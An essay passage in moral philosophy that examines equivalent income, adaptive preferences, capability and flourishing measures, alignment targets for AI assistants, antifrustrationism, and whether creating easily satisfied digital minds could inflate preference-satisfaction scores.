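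The practical difficulty is finding out what people would give up. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of asking them. In studies that compare stated amounts with real payments, mostly about the environment, people say they would pay about twice as much on average as they do pay, though the median ratio is only 1.4. Answers also shift with the wording and with the first amount the interviewer mentions. If Ann and Bob both state twice what they would actually give up, Ann's equivalent income is 25,000 and Bob's is 28,500, so the gap between them is half what their answers implied.

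In a pilot survey around Marseille, 20% of the 542 respondents refused to answer the question or didn't know what to say. In a much smaller study, some people were puzzled that they should spend less after their health improved, because they expected to go out and spend more. Newer surveys let people say that they cannot compare two lives, which turns a person's equivalent income into a range. Burone and co-authors find that measured inequality can vary by up to five points on the 0-to-100 Gini index, depending on how researchers treat these ranges.

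### Blood pressure treatment in France

*Fairness in cost-benefit analysis* (Samson, Schokkaert and colleagues, 2016) used equivalent income to compare ways of treating high blood pressure. Interviewers questioned 3,331 people in France in 2009, and the final sample included 2,413 of them. Respondents reported how much monthly income they would have given up to be in perfect health for the previous year. The average was about €70, which reduced average income, adjusted for household size, from €1,342 to €1,272. The loss was small partly because most people were fairly healthy, and partly because the question left out the risk of death and worry about future illness.

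The researchers then simulated ten years under three policies: no preventive drugs, the drugs that were cheapest overall, and the drugs that saved the most years of life. From the fourth year on, average equivalent income was highest with the cheapest drugs. In the tenth year the monthly averages were €1,131.5 with no drugs, €1,136.5 with the cheapest drugs and €1,136.1 with the most effective ones. A standard analysis that looked only at health ranked the three policies in the same order.

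Two choices about how to apply the measure did affect the ranking. Samson and colleagues gave an equivalent income of zero to anyone who died during the ten years. Leaving out the dead meant that the measure no longer counted preventing a death as a benefit. When they did this and looked at the worst-off 30% of the survivors, giving no drugs ranked first for the first seven years.

The other choice was between judging each person's prospects and judging how people's lives turned out. With ρ = 3, treatment ranked first from the start when the researchers judged outcomes, because a few people without drugs would have strokes or heart attacks and be very badly off. When they judged prospects, giving no drugs ranked first for six years, because each untreated person had only a slightly higher risk. When they also assumed that people were cautious about risk, giving no drugs ranked first for all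 ten years.

### Whether variety matters in itself

Equivalent income takes account of differences in taste but places no value on diversity of taste. If Ann grew to mind her illness as little as Bob does, her equivalent income would rise from 20,000 to 27,000, even though her health and actual income were unchanged. A government could therefore raise its score by persuading everyone like Ann to adopt Bob's preferences.

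The preference test has the same feature. Variety adds to the score only if people want it, and it often lowers the score. Suppose 100 people have to share one city and are evenly split among four designs for it. Only 25 can get their first choice, but if they all wanted the same design, all 100 could. But if everyone wants the same beach, people would be easier to satisfy if some preferred the mountains. Wanting the same thing helps most when people have to share it, as with laws and public spaces, or when there is plenty of it. A very rich future would have plenty of most things, so uniformity might make its population much easier to satisfy.

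Many people would think something had gone wrong if a thousand cultures became one, even if everyone was content. John Stuart Mill gave one reason in *On Liberty* (1859). People learn how to live by seeing others live differently, and if everyone lives the same way, they have no way to discover that they are mistaken. This is a strong argument, but it supports variety as a way for people to learn. A defender of the preference test can accept it, at least if the test uses informed preferences, since people who see no alternatives may not know what they would prefer.

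To show that variety matters in itself, we can compare two futures whose populations are equally satisfied and have nothing left to learn from it. In one, people speak many languages and make many kinds of music, while in the other they all live copies of a single life. Most of us would probably choose the first. Perhaps variety makes a civilisation better in the same way that a library with a thousand different books is better than one with a thousand copies of the same book.

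But a copy of a book is worth less because a reader gains little from it. A person living a copied life gains as much from it as anyone else would, so it seems wrong to say her life adds less because other people's lives resemble hers. A defender of variety can answer that each life is just as good for the person living it, but that the future as a whole also has value, in the way a forest can be more valuable than a plantation with the same number of trees. A defender who gives this answer avoids insulting the person, but has to give up the idea that a future is good only because of what people get from it.

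The usual objection to valuing variety in itself is that it imposes a taste. If the last speakers of a language would rather raise their children in another one, it's hard to see why they should keep it alive for an observer who likes there to be many languages. This is a convincing objection to forcing people to be different, but a weaker one to merely not pushing them towards sameness, because a planner who makes everyone alike to raise the welfare score is also shaping people to suit a standard they didn't choose.

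The preference test could count the observer's wish like any other if it counts wishes about the world at large. Variety would then matter to the extent that present or future people want it. Someone who loves languages may not accept this, since she probably thinks losing them would be bad even if everyone stopped caring about them. On the preference test, a change that removed both the languages and the wish for them might not be a loss, unless the test still counted the wishes people had before the change.

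Experiments have begun to test whether AI makes people more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar, mainly because the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, 2025) found that people's ideas overlapped more when they used ChatGPT. When asked to invent a toy, several ChatGPT users independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

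Both studies measured what people produced over a short time, and people can write alike without wanting the same things. The studies do show how variety can shrink without anyone wanting it to. A writer who accepts a suggestion may well get a sentence she likes better, and she has little reason to think about the thousands of others who accept similar ones. Any loss falls mostly on readers, who might have preferred more variety but had no say in how each writer worked.

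## Contented people in poor conditions

Equivalent income ranks Bob above Ann because he minds their illness less than she does, whatever the reason. He may just be easygoing, or he may have been ill since childhood and given up on good health long ago. In the second case, his indifference is part of the harm the illness has done him.

Amartya Sen often illustrated this with a survey that a public health institute conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after a terrible famine in Bengal. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Women in the region tended to get less food and medical care than men, so Sen thought the widows had come to see poor health as normal. The survey covered health rather than wants, but a woman who does not think of herself as ill has no reason to want a doctor.

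The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. The women did the heaviest work, but the men earned more, and only men could move up to better jobs. Jayamma did not complain, because she thought this was the way things were. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

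### How wants shrink to fit the options

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants shaped by poor conditions. In the standard case, as Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, people scale back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible.

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Thinking less of the grapes relieves his frustration at wanting something out of reach. He neither chooses this change of mind nor notices it, so Elster says his preference is not autonomous.

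Deliberate changes in preference and changes that come from learning can both look like adaptive preferences. A runner with a ruined knee may deliberately teach herself to love chess. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country may learn that she prefers the country. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change. If the fox in Aesop's fable wants the grapes again once the branch is lowered, he had stopped wanting them only because they were too high.

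The fox doesn't want the grapes he can't reach, so he loses nothing by his own preferences. But he has those preferences only because he can't reach the grapes, so they are poor evidence that going without them does him no harm.

When people adapt to bad conditions, their saying that they lack nothing important can be poor evidence that their conditions are good. Suppose 80% of people in good conditions say this. If only 20% of people in bad conditions say it too, then hearing it from someone raises the odds that her conditions are good by a factor of four. If adaptation raises the 20% to 75%, the factor falls below 1.1.

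A desire theorist doesn't treat wants as evidence of what is good for people, so he can't say Jayamma's wants are misleading in this way. He has to either accept that she is doing well, at least as far as her wages are concerned, or judge by what she would want in other circumstances.

Adaptation also makes it hard to tell whether a life is improving. Suppose a girl who has never been to school wants four things and has all of them. After she has been to school, she wants twelve things and has nine. The share of her wants that are satisfied falls from 100% to 75%, but the number rises from four to nine. We could instead ask her which life she prefers overall, but her answer might be different before and after she goes to school.

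### Whether modest wants need correcting

Counting only informed preferences deals with some of these cases. Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better services. Their earlier silence apparently came from a lack of information, so a test based on informed preferences would not have counted it.

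Information helps less when the person already has the facts. Jayamma presumably knew that the men earned more, but she may not have believed that she was entitled to the same pay. A defender of the test has to decide whether that belief is information or a value, because if it is a value, correcting her preferences means giving her someone else's values.

The philosopher Serene Khader replies differently, arguing that many apparent cases of adaptation are sensible bargains. A woman who gives her sons the best food may do so because she depends on them for support in old age, not because she thinks she deserves less. She may be trading her health for security because nobody offers her both. An outsider who sees only her choice will mistake what she prefers among the options she has for what she would prefer among all possible options.

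Khader's point helps the preference test. If we asked this woman to rank every possible arrangement, she would put having both plenty of food and security first, and the test would correctly count her present life as a poor one. In such cases, the mistake is to infer people's preferences from their choices.

Khader thinks some preferences are adaptive in a troubling way because they conflict with people's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably be given up in better ones. She doesn't accept that people with such preferences lack autonomy, and she wants development workers to consult them rather than decide for them. But her definition relies on an account of basic flourishing, so we can't use preferences alone to decide which preferences to distrust.

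*Amartya Sen as paternalist*, a commentary from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, objects to Sen's doubts about treating people's choices as a reasonable indicator of value. It argues that his discussion of adaptive preferences often points towards a dangerous form of paternalism. Wanting less is also not always a mistake. The Stoics and Epicureans taught people to limit their wants, and Breakey notes that few commentators would wholly disregard adaptive preferences.

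Sen's defenders can answer that we can doubt whether a person's contentment proves her life is good without overruling her. Someone could offer Jayamma equal pay and let her turn it down. This is a good answer when new options cost little. It is weaker when a village wants a temple, there is only enough money for a temple or a clinic, and a planner builds the clinic, because he has then put his judgment above the villagers'.

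### Measuring what people are able to do

Sen proposes looking instead at what people can do and be. In his terms, a person's functionings are the things she actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, and her capabilities are the functionings open to her. A man who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as a man who is starving, but only the fasting man has the capability to be well nourished. On this measure, a widow who can't get medical care is deprived even if she says she feels fine.

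Sen did not draw up a fixed list of capabilities, because he thought each society should choose through public discussion. Nussbaum did, and her list has ten entries:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's life
- affiliation with other people
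- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She wants governments to bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each capability. A surplus of play cannot make up for a lack of bodily integrity. People remain free not to use a capability, which partly answers the complaint about paternalism. But someone still has to write the list, and anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each capability counts.

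### Asking people how they are doing

Researchers who study flourishing have mostly used surveys. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave of a survey of 202,898 people, with nationally representative samples from 22 countries. The researchers planned to question the same people every year for five years. The main index averages the scores from 12 questions, each scored from 0 to 10, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

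The national averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against ranking countries by these averages, since people in different countries may understand the questions and use the scale differently. They find it more striking that people in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives. They suggest that declining religion may explain much of this pattern, and do not claim that wealth causes it.

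The problem of adaptation still applies to the survey, because all 12 questions ask people for their own judgment. A Singur widow might well have rated her health 8 out of 10. Even the financial questions ask how often people *worry* about expenses, food and housing, and a person can worry less by expecting less. Adaptation also affects measures of happiness, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being. Adaptation might also explain part of the finding about meaning, if people in richer countries expect more from a meaningful life.

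Surveying the same people over time should help researchers detect adaptation. One sign would be if someone's income fell sharply and her answers recovered within two years but her income did not. Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026) announced that anyone can now download the study's first two waves of data, so researchers can begin to look for this. But the study includes no low-income countries, so it leaves out many of the people Sen was most concerned about.

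### Letting ordinary people set the weights

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, partly combine the two approaches by asking ordinary people how much they value each item on a list of 136 aspects of well-being. The list draws on philosophy, psychology and economics, and includes freedoms, morality and relationships as well as happiness.

They presented more than 4,600 Americans with pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer a little more happiness, and the other a little more freedom of choice. By varying the aspects and amounts at random, they could estimate how much one extra point of each aspect was worth to people. The change in a person's well-being is then roughly

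Δu ≈ Σ mₖ × Δwₖ

where Δwₖ is the change in her rating on aspect k and mₖ is the value of one more point of it. Suppose a point of happiness is worth 3 and a point of freedom is worth 2. If a woman's happiness rises by 10 points and her freedom falls by 20, the index changes by 30 − 40 = −10. She is happier but, by these weights, worse off.

In one survey, happiness, life satisfaction and health had high weights, as did aspects related to family, security, values and having options. When respondents chose between national policies rather than options for themselves, they also gave high weights to political rights and compassion towards the poor. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a later survey in which 3,358 people made over a million choices about 126 aspects. According to the abstract, the importance of family relationships in the results supports Aristotle's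 idea of a flourishing life.

Benjamin and colleagues prefer to base weights on people's stated preferences rather than on expert judgment, which they consider paternalistic. They also hope that choosing between abstract options makes people more reflective. But a person who has given up on freedom may say it matters little to her, so her weights, like her ratings, can adapt to her conditions. Averaging weights across a whole population would reduce this problem, unless nearly everyone had adapted in the same way.

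### The experience machine

Surveys about Nozick's experience machine suggest that people adapt to comfortable lives too, and grow attached to them. Nozick took most people's refusal to enter the machine as a sign that we want to live in contact with reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine, and then to choose between staying and leaving.

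| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| It is not like the life they know | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a very rich artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, far more of the students would have left for Monaco. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. But this can't fully explain the results, because about half of the students gave up a familiar and pleasant life for their real one even when they knew almost nothing about it. Dan Weijers later found that a large majority rejected Nozick's machine for themselves, while opinion was fairly evenly split about what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in such a machine.

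The answers were hypothetical, but they weaken the argument from the machine. They also create a problem for the preference test. A novelist who enters the machine by mistake doesn't get what she wants, but if she gets used to it, learns the truth and chooses to stay, the test counts the same life as a success.

### A rich and idle future

In one imagined future, AI systems do all the work and run the government. Everyone has a comfortable home and excellent medical care. People spend their days on games and stories that the systems make for them, and few learn anything difficult. Their lives resemble those of Russell's lotus eaters, and when asked what else they would like, they can't think of anything.

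| Measure | Verdict on this future |
|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Very good, because people have nearly everything they want |
| Informed preferences | Depends on whether they would still choose this life after learning about others |
| Sen's capabilities | Good if they could still live differently, bad if they have lost the ability |
| Nussbaum's list | Good on health and play, but poor on political control if people can no longer take part in government |
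| Global Flourishing Study index | Probably high, even if people report little meaning |
| Benjamin and colleagues' index | Depends on whose weights we use, and may not be able to rank so large a change |

The flourishing index is an average, so it could be high even if people scored low in some areas. Suppose people rate themselves 9.5 on the eight questions about happiness, health, relationships and financial worry, but 4 on the four questions about meaning and character. Their average is (8 × 9.5 + 4 × 4) / 12, or about 7.7, which is higher than the 7.11 that the study found in the United States. Anyone using the index to judge such a future would need to look at the six areas separately.

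The study also gives some evidence about life without work. Unemployed people had an average flourishing score of 6.51, compared with 7.20 for employees and 7.32 for retired people. This suggests that having no job is worst for people who want one or need the money, and neither situation would be common in this future. The evidence is weak, though, because retired people are older, flourishing generally rose with age, and most retired people had spent decades working.

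Elster's objection doesn't clearly apply here. The fox stops wanting grapes because he can't have them, but these people could have almost anything. If they know about other ways of living and can take them up, their preference for games isn't sour grapes. A critic would have to say that the games are a poor use of a life even for someone who freely chose them. An objective list theorist can say this, but a desire theorist can't.

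By Sen's measure, a future with AI could have the same fault as the kiln, however comfortable it was. After several generations of relying on AI systems, people may be unable to govern themselves even though no law forbids it. Their children would then grow up with fewer real options and might come to want only what was left. Whether this happens depends on what people keep learning to do, which a survey of their satisfaction would not measure.

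### What an AI should align with

An AI assistant in that future would have to decide how far to do what its user asks. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things the assistant could align with. Suppose Leo asks his assistant to arrange another day of games.

- *Instructions.* It does literally what he says.
- *Expressed intentions.* It does what he means, so it doesn't lock the door to stop his friends from interrupting.
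- *Revealed preferences.* It works out from his behaviour that he likes games, and might arrange them without his asking.
- *Informed preferences.* If he would love playing the piano but has never tried it, it might suggest lessons.
- *Interest or well-being.* It does what is objectively best for him, which may mean pressing him to learn something or to see his friends.
- *Values.* It does what it morally ought to do, as Leo or his society defines this.

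Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because people sometimes want things that harm them, and sometimes want to control or hurt others. He also quotes Sen's remark that people with little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations". Informed preferences solve only part of this, because a rational, well-informed person can still want to harm himself. Well-being is a better standard, and Gabriel thinks people disagree about it less than philosophers' disputes suggest. But it doesn't determine how an AI should weigh one person's interests against another's, or whose interests count.

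He therefore favours values, meaning principles that can combine the other options. For example, an AI might follow a person's directions within limits that protect everyone's basic interests. He thinks we need a fair way for people with different moral beliefs to choose these principles, but that we don't need to find the true moral theory first. This seems sensible for the people alive today. In the idle future, though, everyone might share the same adaptation and sincerely agree on principles that approve of Leo's day, and a fair process couldn't correct that.

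### Whether preferences and well-being diverge

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of their reasons is that preferences and well-being "frequently diverge", so a system trained to satisfy preferences can work against its users' ultimate goals.

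Laukkonen and colleagues are aware of the danger of paternalism, and want users and communities to decide what the system should aim for. One person might want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another asks for one that holds him to his long-term goals. Letting users choose helps someone who wishes he played fewer games, but not Leo, who is content and would never ask for that kind of help. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist what a person wants for the sake of his long-term flourishing, but leave the question open.

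The passage gives three examples of how users' preferences and well-being might diverge: users might prefer flattery to truth, quick answers to real understanding, or an engaging conversation to insight. These examples are plausible but hypothetical. The only work cited in support, a critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is mainly a philosophical argument and does not measure how often preferences and well-being diverge, so the passage gives no evidence that they do so "frequently".

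Part of the difficulty is that the claim can mean different things. It may mean that what people choose differs from what they want on reflection, and there is some evidence for this outside AI. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that in the United States and Canada, people likely to smoke were happier when cigarette taxes were higher. One explanation is that the taxes helped them smoke less, which they already wanted to do. A defender of the preference test can accept such cases, since they only show that we should count the reflective preference. The flattery example seems to be one of these cases, because most people who enjoy flattery would also say they want the truth.

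The claim may instead mean that what people prefer differs from what makes them happy. In an earlier study, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people to choose between two hypothetical options and to predict which would give them greater subjective well-being, such as happiness or life satisfaction. The two answers usually matched, but with systematic exceptions. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain people's choices even after accounting for predicted well-being. So people sometimes prefer purpose to happiness, which is nearly the opposite of preferring flattery to truth. However, their predictions about what will make them happy may be wrong.

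Finally, the claim may mean that people can want a life, be happy in it and endorse it on reflection, and still not flourish. Leo's case requires this meaning if he knows he could have lived differently. Surveys could show how much he has learned, how many friends he has and whether he could manage without his assistant, but they could not show that these things are good for him if he doesn't want them. *Positive Alignment* offers no evidence on that question that would persuade a desire theorist.

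## New minds made with wants that are easy to satisfy

The people of Leo's idle future came to want what they already had. A planner who cared only about the preference-satisfaction score could raise it faster by creating new wants and satisfying them at once. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, shows what is wrong with this by imagining an addictive drug that causes strong daily cravings and comes with a free lifetime supply. A craving hurts only if you leave it unmet for an hour. You would rather not be an addict and will always regret it, but only mildly, because the main nuisance is remembering to carry the drug with you.

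Parfit's "Summative" theory gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, depending on its intensity, and adds them up. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug, and each day you gain 10 from satisfying your craving and lose 3 because your wish to be free of the addiction goes unfulfilled. You gain 7 a day, or 2,555 a year, so the theory implies that the person who injected you has greatly benefited you. Parfit finds this implausible, and thinks you don't have to be a hedonist to agree.

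One obvious repair is to ignore any desire that you would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony can't be bad for the person in it. Someone in agony wants very badly not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have this desire, since a state she didn't mind wouldn't be painful. The repair would therefore ignore her desire.

Parfit favours Global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. If you would prefer not to become addicted to a drug, and once addicted would prefer to be cured, the life without the drug is better. The cravings don't count separately, because your global preference already takes them into account. Global theories can also rank a short, excellent life above a very long, dull one, which adding up the value of each year may not do. If an excellent year is worth 100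 and a barely worthwhile one is worth 1, 5,001 dull years add up to more than fifty excellent ones. Parfit would choose the fifty years, and thinks he would probably still prefer them while living the dull life.

But global preferences can also depend on which life a person gets. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only his actual preferences counted, whichever he chose would count as better. He therefore compares how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play is better for him.

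This comparison brings back part of the problem in Parfit's drug example. Suppose the injection also made you passionately glad to be an addict, and that without it you would be only mildly glad to be free. By this comparison, the addicted life would be better. Parfit avoids this result only by stipulating that you would always regret the addiction. Someone building a mind from scratch could make it love its whole life, and it would have no earlier preferences to weigh against this.

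### Whether a satisfied want adds anything

One could block all such schemes by denying that new satisfied preferences are worth anything. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argued that a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He called this antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a short research note, quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

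Fehige asks us to imagine that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. It is hard to see how we have done her a favour. The philosopher Peter Singer compares views like this to a ledger in which every new preference is a debit. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so creating a preference can at best break even.

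Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, sets out the case for the opposite view, that new satisfied desires do benefit people. We seem to help a friend when we introduce her to a hobby she comes to love. And if new satisfied desires add nothing, it is hard to explain why death is bad for a newborn or a carefree teenager who has few desires about the distant future. Defenders of Fehige's view can reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy herself and the hobby gave her a new way to do it. That reply doesn't work for the newborn, who so far wants little more than milk and warmth.

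The usual objection to antifrustrationism is that it favours an empty world. On this view, someone with 99 of her 100 preferences satisfied is worse off than if she had never been born, and a life in which every preference is satisfied is only as good as never being born. Dietz calls this radically pessimistic and reports that Fehige accepts it.

On this view, killing everyone today would be bad because it would frustrate most of what the living want, but letting life go on could eventually frustrate more preferences. Suppose 8 billion people have 10 equal preferences each, and 7 of each person's 10 will be satisfied if life goes on. Extinction would then frustrate an additional 56 billion preferences. But if everyone born later also ends up with 3 frustrated preferences, the next 19 billion people will add 57 billion. Counting what the dead wanted for their descendants raises the number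 of births needed, but a long enough future would still pass it, unless later people were frustrated much less often than we are.

Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism captures what bothers people about Kate's pill. They dislike changing a person's wants to fit the world, when helping her should mean changing the world to fit her wants. The philosopher Brian Barry made this point in 1989, saying that one can favour making desires satisfied but be "neutral about making satisfied desires". Someone can believe this without thinking that life is mostly a build-up of unsatisfied desires that count against it.

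### Cheap minds and utility monsters

Kate existed before anyone gave her the pill, but in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that someone designs from the start. A designer could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that a certain red button be pressed at least once. The designer could also try to give it preferences far stronger than any human's. That would make it a kind of utility monster, Nozick's name for a being to whom he thought utilitarians would have to give everything. Shulman and Bostrom find the name offensive and use *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets superhuman amounts of well-being from resources.

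Very strong preferences are harder to make sense of than easily satisfied ones, because we can't tell from a mind's choices how strong its preferences are compared with another mind's. One proposal puts all preferences on a common scale that gives every mind an equal say, for example by scoring each mind's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. On this scale, a utility monster's strongest preferences count for no more than anyone else's.

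Giving every mind the same maximum score makes easily satisfied minds more of a problem. A mind that wants only a button pressed reaches the maximum score of 1 as soon as someone presses it, while a human with a complicated life might spend eighty years at 0.7. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving every mind an equal say could also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. Weights based on what each party could get by bargaining would avoid this, but they think this approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right", and it offers nothing to those with no power to bargain.

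The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish one mind that outweighs us from many minds that do so jointly. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they describe is rapid reproduction. The complaint is fair, and the distinction affects which remedies work. A cap on each individual's score stops a single mind from outweighing us but not a large group, and the usual principle that everyone counts equally supports giving a larger group more total weight.

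The crowd is also the more likely of the two. Software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow until hardware ran short. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might let each mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. That would multiply the weight of its wants under the duration rule that Bostrom applied to Alice's yellow wall.

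We could refuse to count silly preferences, or count only those that a mind endorses and takes pleasure in satisfying. Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could meet such conditions. People want love, knowledge, company and achievement, and a designer could give digital minds close equivalents in virtual reality, along with the joy and the endorsement. That seems right, but it changes the example. A mind with friends, projects and things to learn may simply have a good life that takes few resources to support, and an objective list theorist could welcome it. The suspicion that someone is creating minds just to raise the count of satisfied preferences applies mainly to the mind with the button.

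### Preference without consciousness

On a functionalist account, a system prefers one thing to another if attributing that preference to it, along with some beliefs, helps explain its behaviour. It is much easier to make a machine with preferences in this sense than to show that it is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could clearly have such preferences. They assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but add that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, and mention Shelly Kagan's discussion of unconscious AI systems that act as agents.

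The preference test makes it harder to justify counting only the preferences of conscious minds. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery is satisfied even though he never hears about it, and a mother still wants her children to be safe while she is in a dreamless sleep. If a preference can be satisfied without the person experiencing its satisfaction, a critic can ask why having a preference should require any experience.

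One answer is that the mother is still someone to whom things matter, even if she is unconscious tonight. A machine that has never had an experience may move towards a goal as a river runs to the sea, without being someone for whom the outcome could be good or bad. People who find this convincing will say that a being must be conscious at some point to count at all, even if it needn't be conscious when its preference is satisfied. Their opponents can reply that an agent that makes plans, reconsiders its aims and resists interference is nothing like a river, and that its behaviour shows what matters to it.

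Even without consciousness as a condition, the functionalist account does not count a program as having a preference merely because it contains the sentence "I want there to be fourteen stars." For the preference to explain anything, the program would need to be disposed to act if the stars began to disappear, or to choose between options according to how many would be left. This requirement rules out the simplest programs, but a determined builder could soon meet it on a large scale, because a slightly more complex program can have a few such dispositions and be copied a billion times.

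### Ten humans and a thousand new minds

Suppose ten humans have 10 equally important preferences each, and 70 of the 100 are satisfied. Someone can add 1,000 digital minds, each with one trivial preference that is already satisfied, or can painlessly kill the humans and replace them with these minds. The last row of the table shows the case where the test still counts the dead humans and death has frustrated all their preferences.

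| | Satisfied preferences | Share satisfied | Frustrated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten humans | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| Ten humans and 1,000 new minds | 1,070 | 97.3% | 30 |
| 1,000 new minds instead of the humans | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| The same, with the humans counted as past people | 1,000 | 90.9% | 100 |

Adding the minds changes nothing for the humans, yet the total rises fifteenfold and the share rises to almost 100%. Only the number of frustrated preferences stays the same, as Fehige would want. But if the minds replace the humans, that number falls from 30 to 0, so replacing them is an improvement by his measure. Removing the humans without creating any minds would be just as much of an improvement.

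Counting the dead humans reverses the verdict on frustration, since 100 frustrated preferences are worse than 30. It doesn't reverse the other two. Replacement still raises the total from 70 to 1,000 and the share from 70% to 90.9%, even though the assumption about death is as unfavourable to replacement as it could be. (If one of the humans wanted to climb a mountain and did, killing her afterwards doesn't undo it.)

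When there is room for everybody, adding the new minds scores better on all three measures than replacing the humans, provided the preferences of the dead are counted. But room may run out, because humans take more resources to keep alive than the new minds take to run. If the resources that keep the ten humans alive could run another 4,000 minds, replacing the humans would satisfy 5,000 preferences, or 98% of the total. Both figures are higher than if the humans had stayed.

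A defender might say that a human preference matters more than a wish about a button. Suppose it matters *w* times as much, and we subtract frustrated preferences from satisfied ones, as a Summative theory does. Keeping the humans is then worth 40*w*, and replacing them is worth 1,000 − 100*w*, so keeping them is better if *w* is more than about 7. With 10,000 new minds, *w* would have to be more than about 71. Making more copies can overcome any fixed weight, so the weight protects us only if minds are hard to make in large numbers or if a trivial preference counts for nothing.

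### Fixing the people counted

The padding works because the people counted change along with the future. We could instead fix the list at one date, as with the light cone drawn around the moment when an AI starts up. If only the ten humans count, adding the minds leaves the score at 70 satisfied, 70% and 30 frustrated. Replacing the humans gives 0, 0% and 100. Replacement is now the worst option on every measure, whether or not the test counts people who are already dead. (The list fixes who counts but not what they want, so a planner could still try to change the wants of the ten.)

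*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, defends a similar restriction on preferences themselves, counting only those that exist now or those that will exist whatever we choose. It notes that killing people and replacing them with happier ones has the same structure as overwriting one person's desires with desires that are easier to satisfy. The essay also considers permitting replacement when the gain is large enough, but rejects this compromise because it still imposes too much on people. A more practical objection is that someone who can copy minds easily can reach any threshold by making enough copies.

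A fixed list has the ugly consequence that the suffering of new minds doesn't count in itself. If the 1,000 new minds live in torment and none of the ten humans cares, the score doesn't change. If each human had a satisfied preference that no mind should suffer like this, the total falls from 70 to 60, but a million more tormented minds would then make no difference, because all ten preferences have already failed. Letting preferences be satisfied by degrees would help, but the victims would still count only through other people's concern for them. The essay on replaceability accepts a less shocking consequence, that preventing extinction probably matters less on such views, because the good lives of people not yet born add nothing in themselves.

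Some philosophers try to keep the protection without the cruelty by counting bad new lives but not good ones. We could count all of the humans' preferences, but only the frustrated preferences of anyone created later. The tormented minds would then lower the score, and the minds with the button wouldn't change it. But an ordinary child will have some frustrated preferences too, so having her would make the future worse, much as Fehige's view implies. Shulman and Bostrom describe a milder version, in which good new lives can offset bad ones but can't add anything beyond that. Having an ordinary child then doesn't make the future worse if most of what she wants comes true. But a builder could also offset a tormented mind by creating a few more that are pleased about a button, which few people would accept as compensation.

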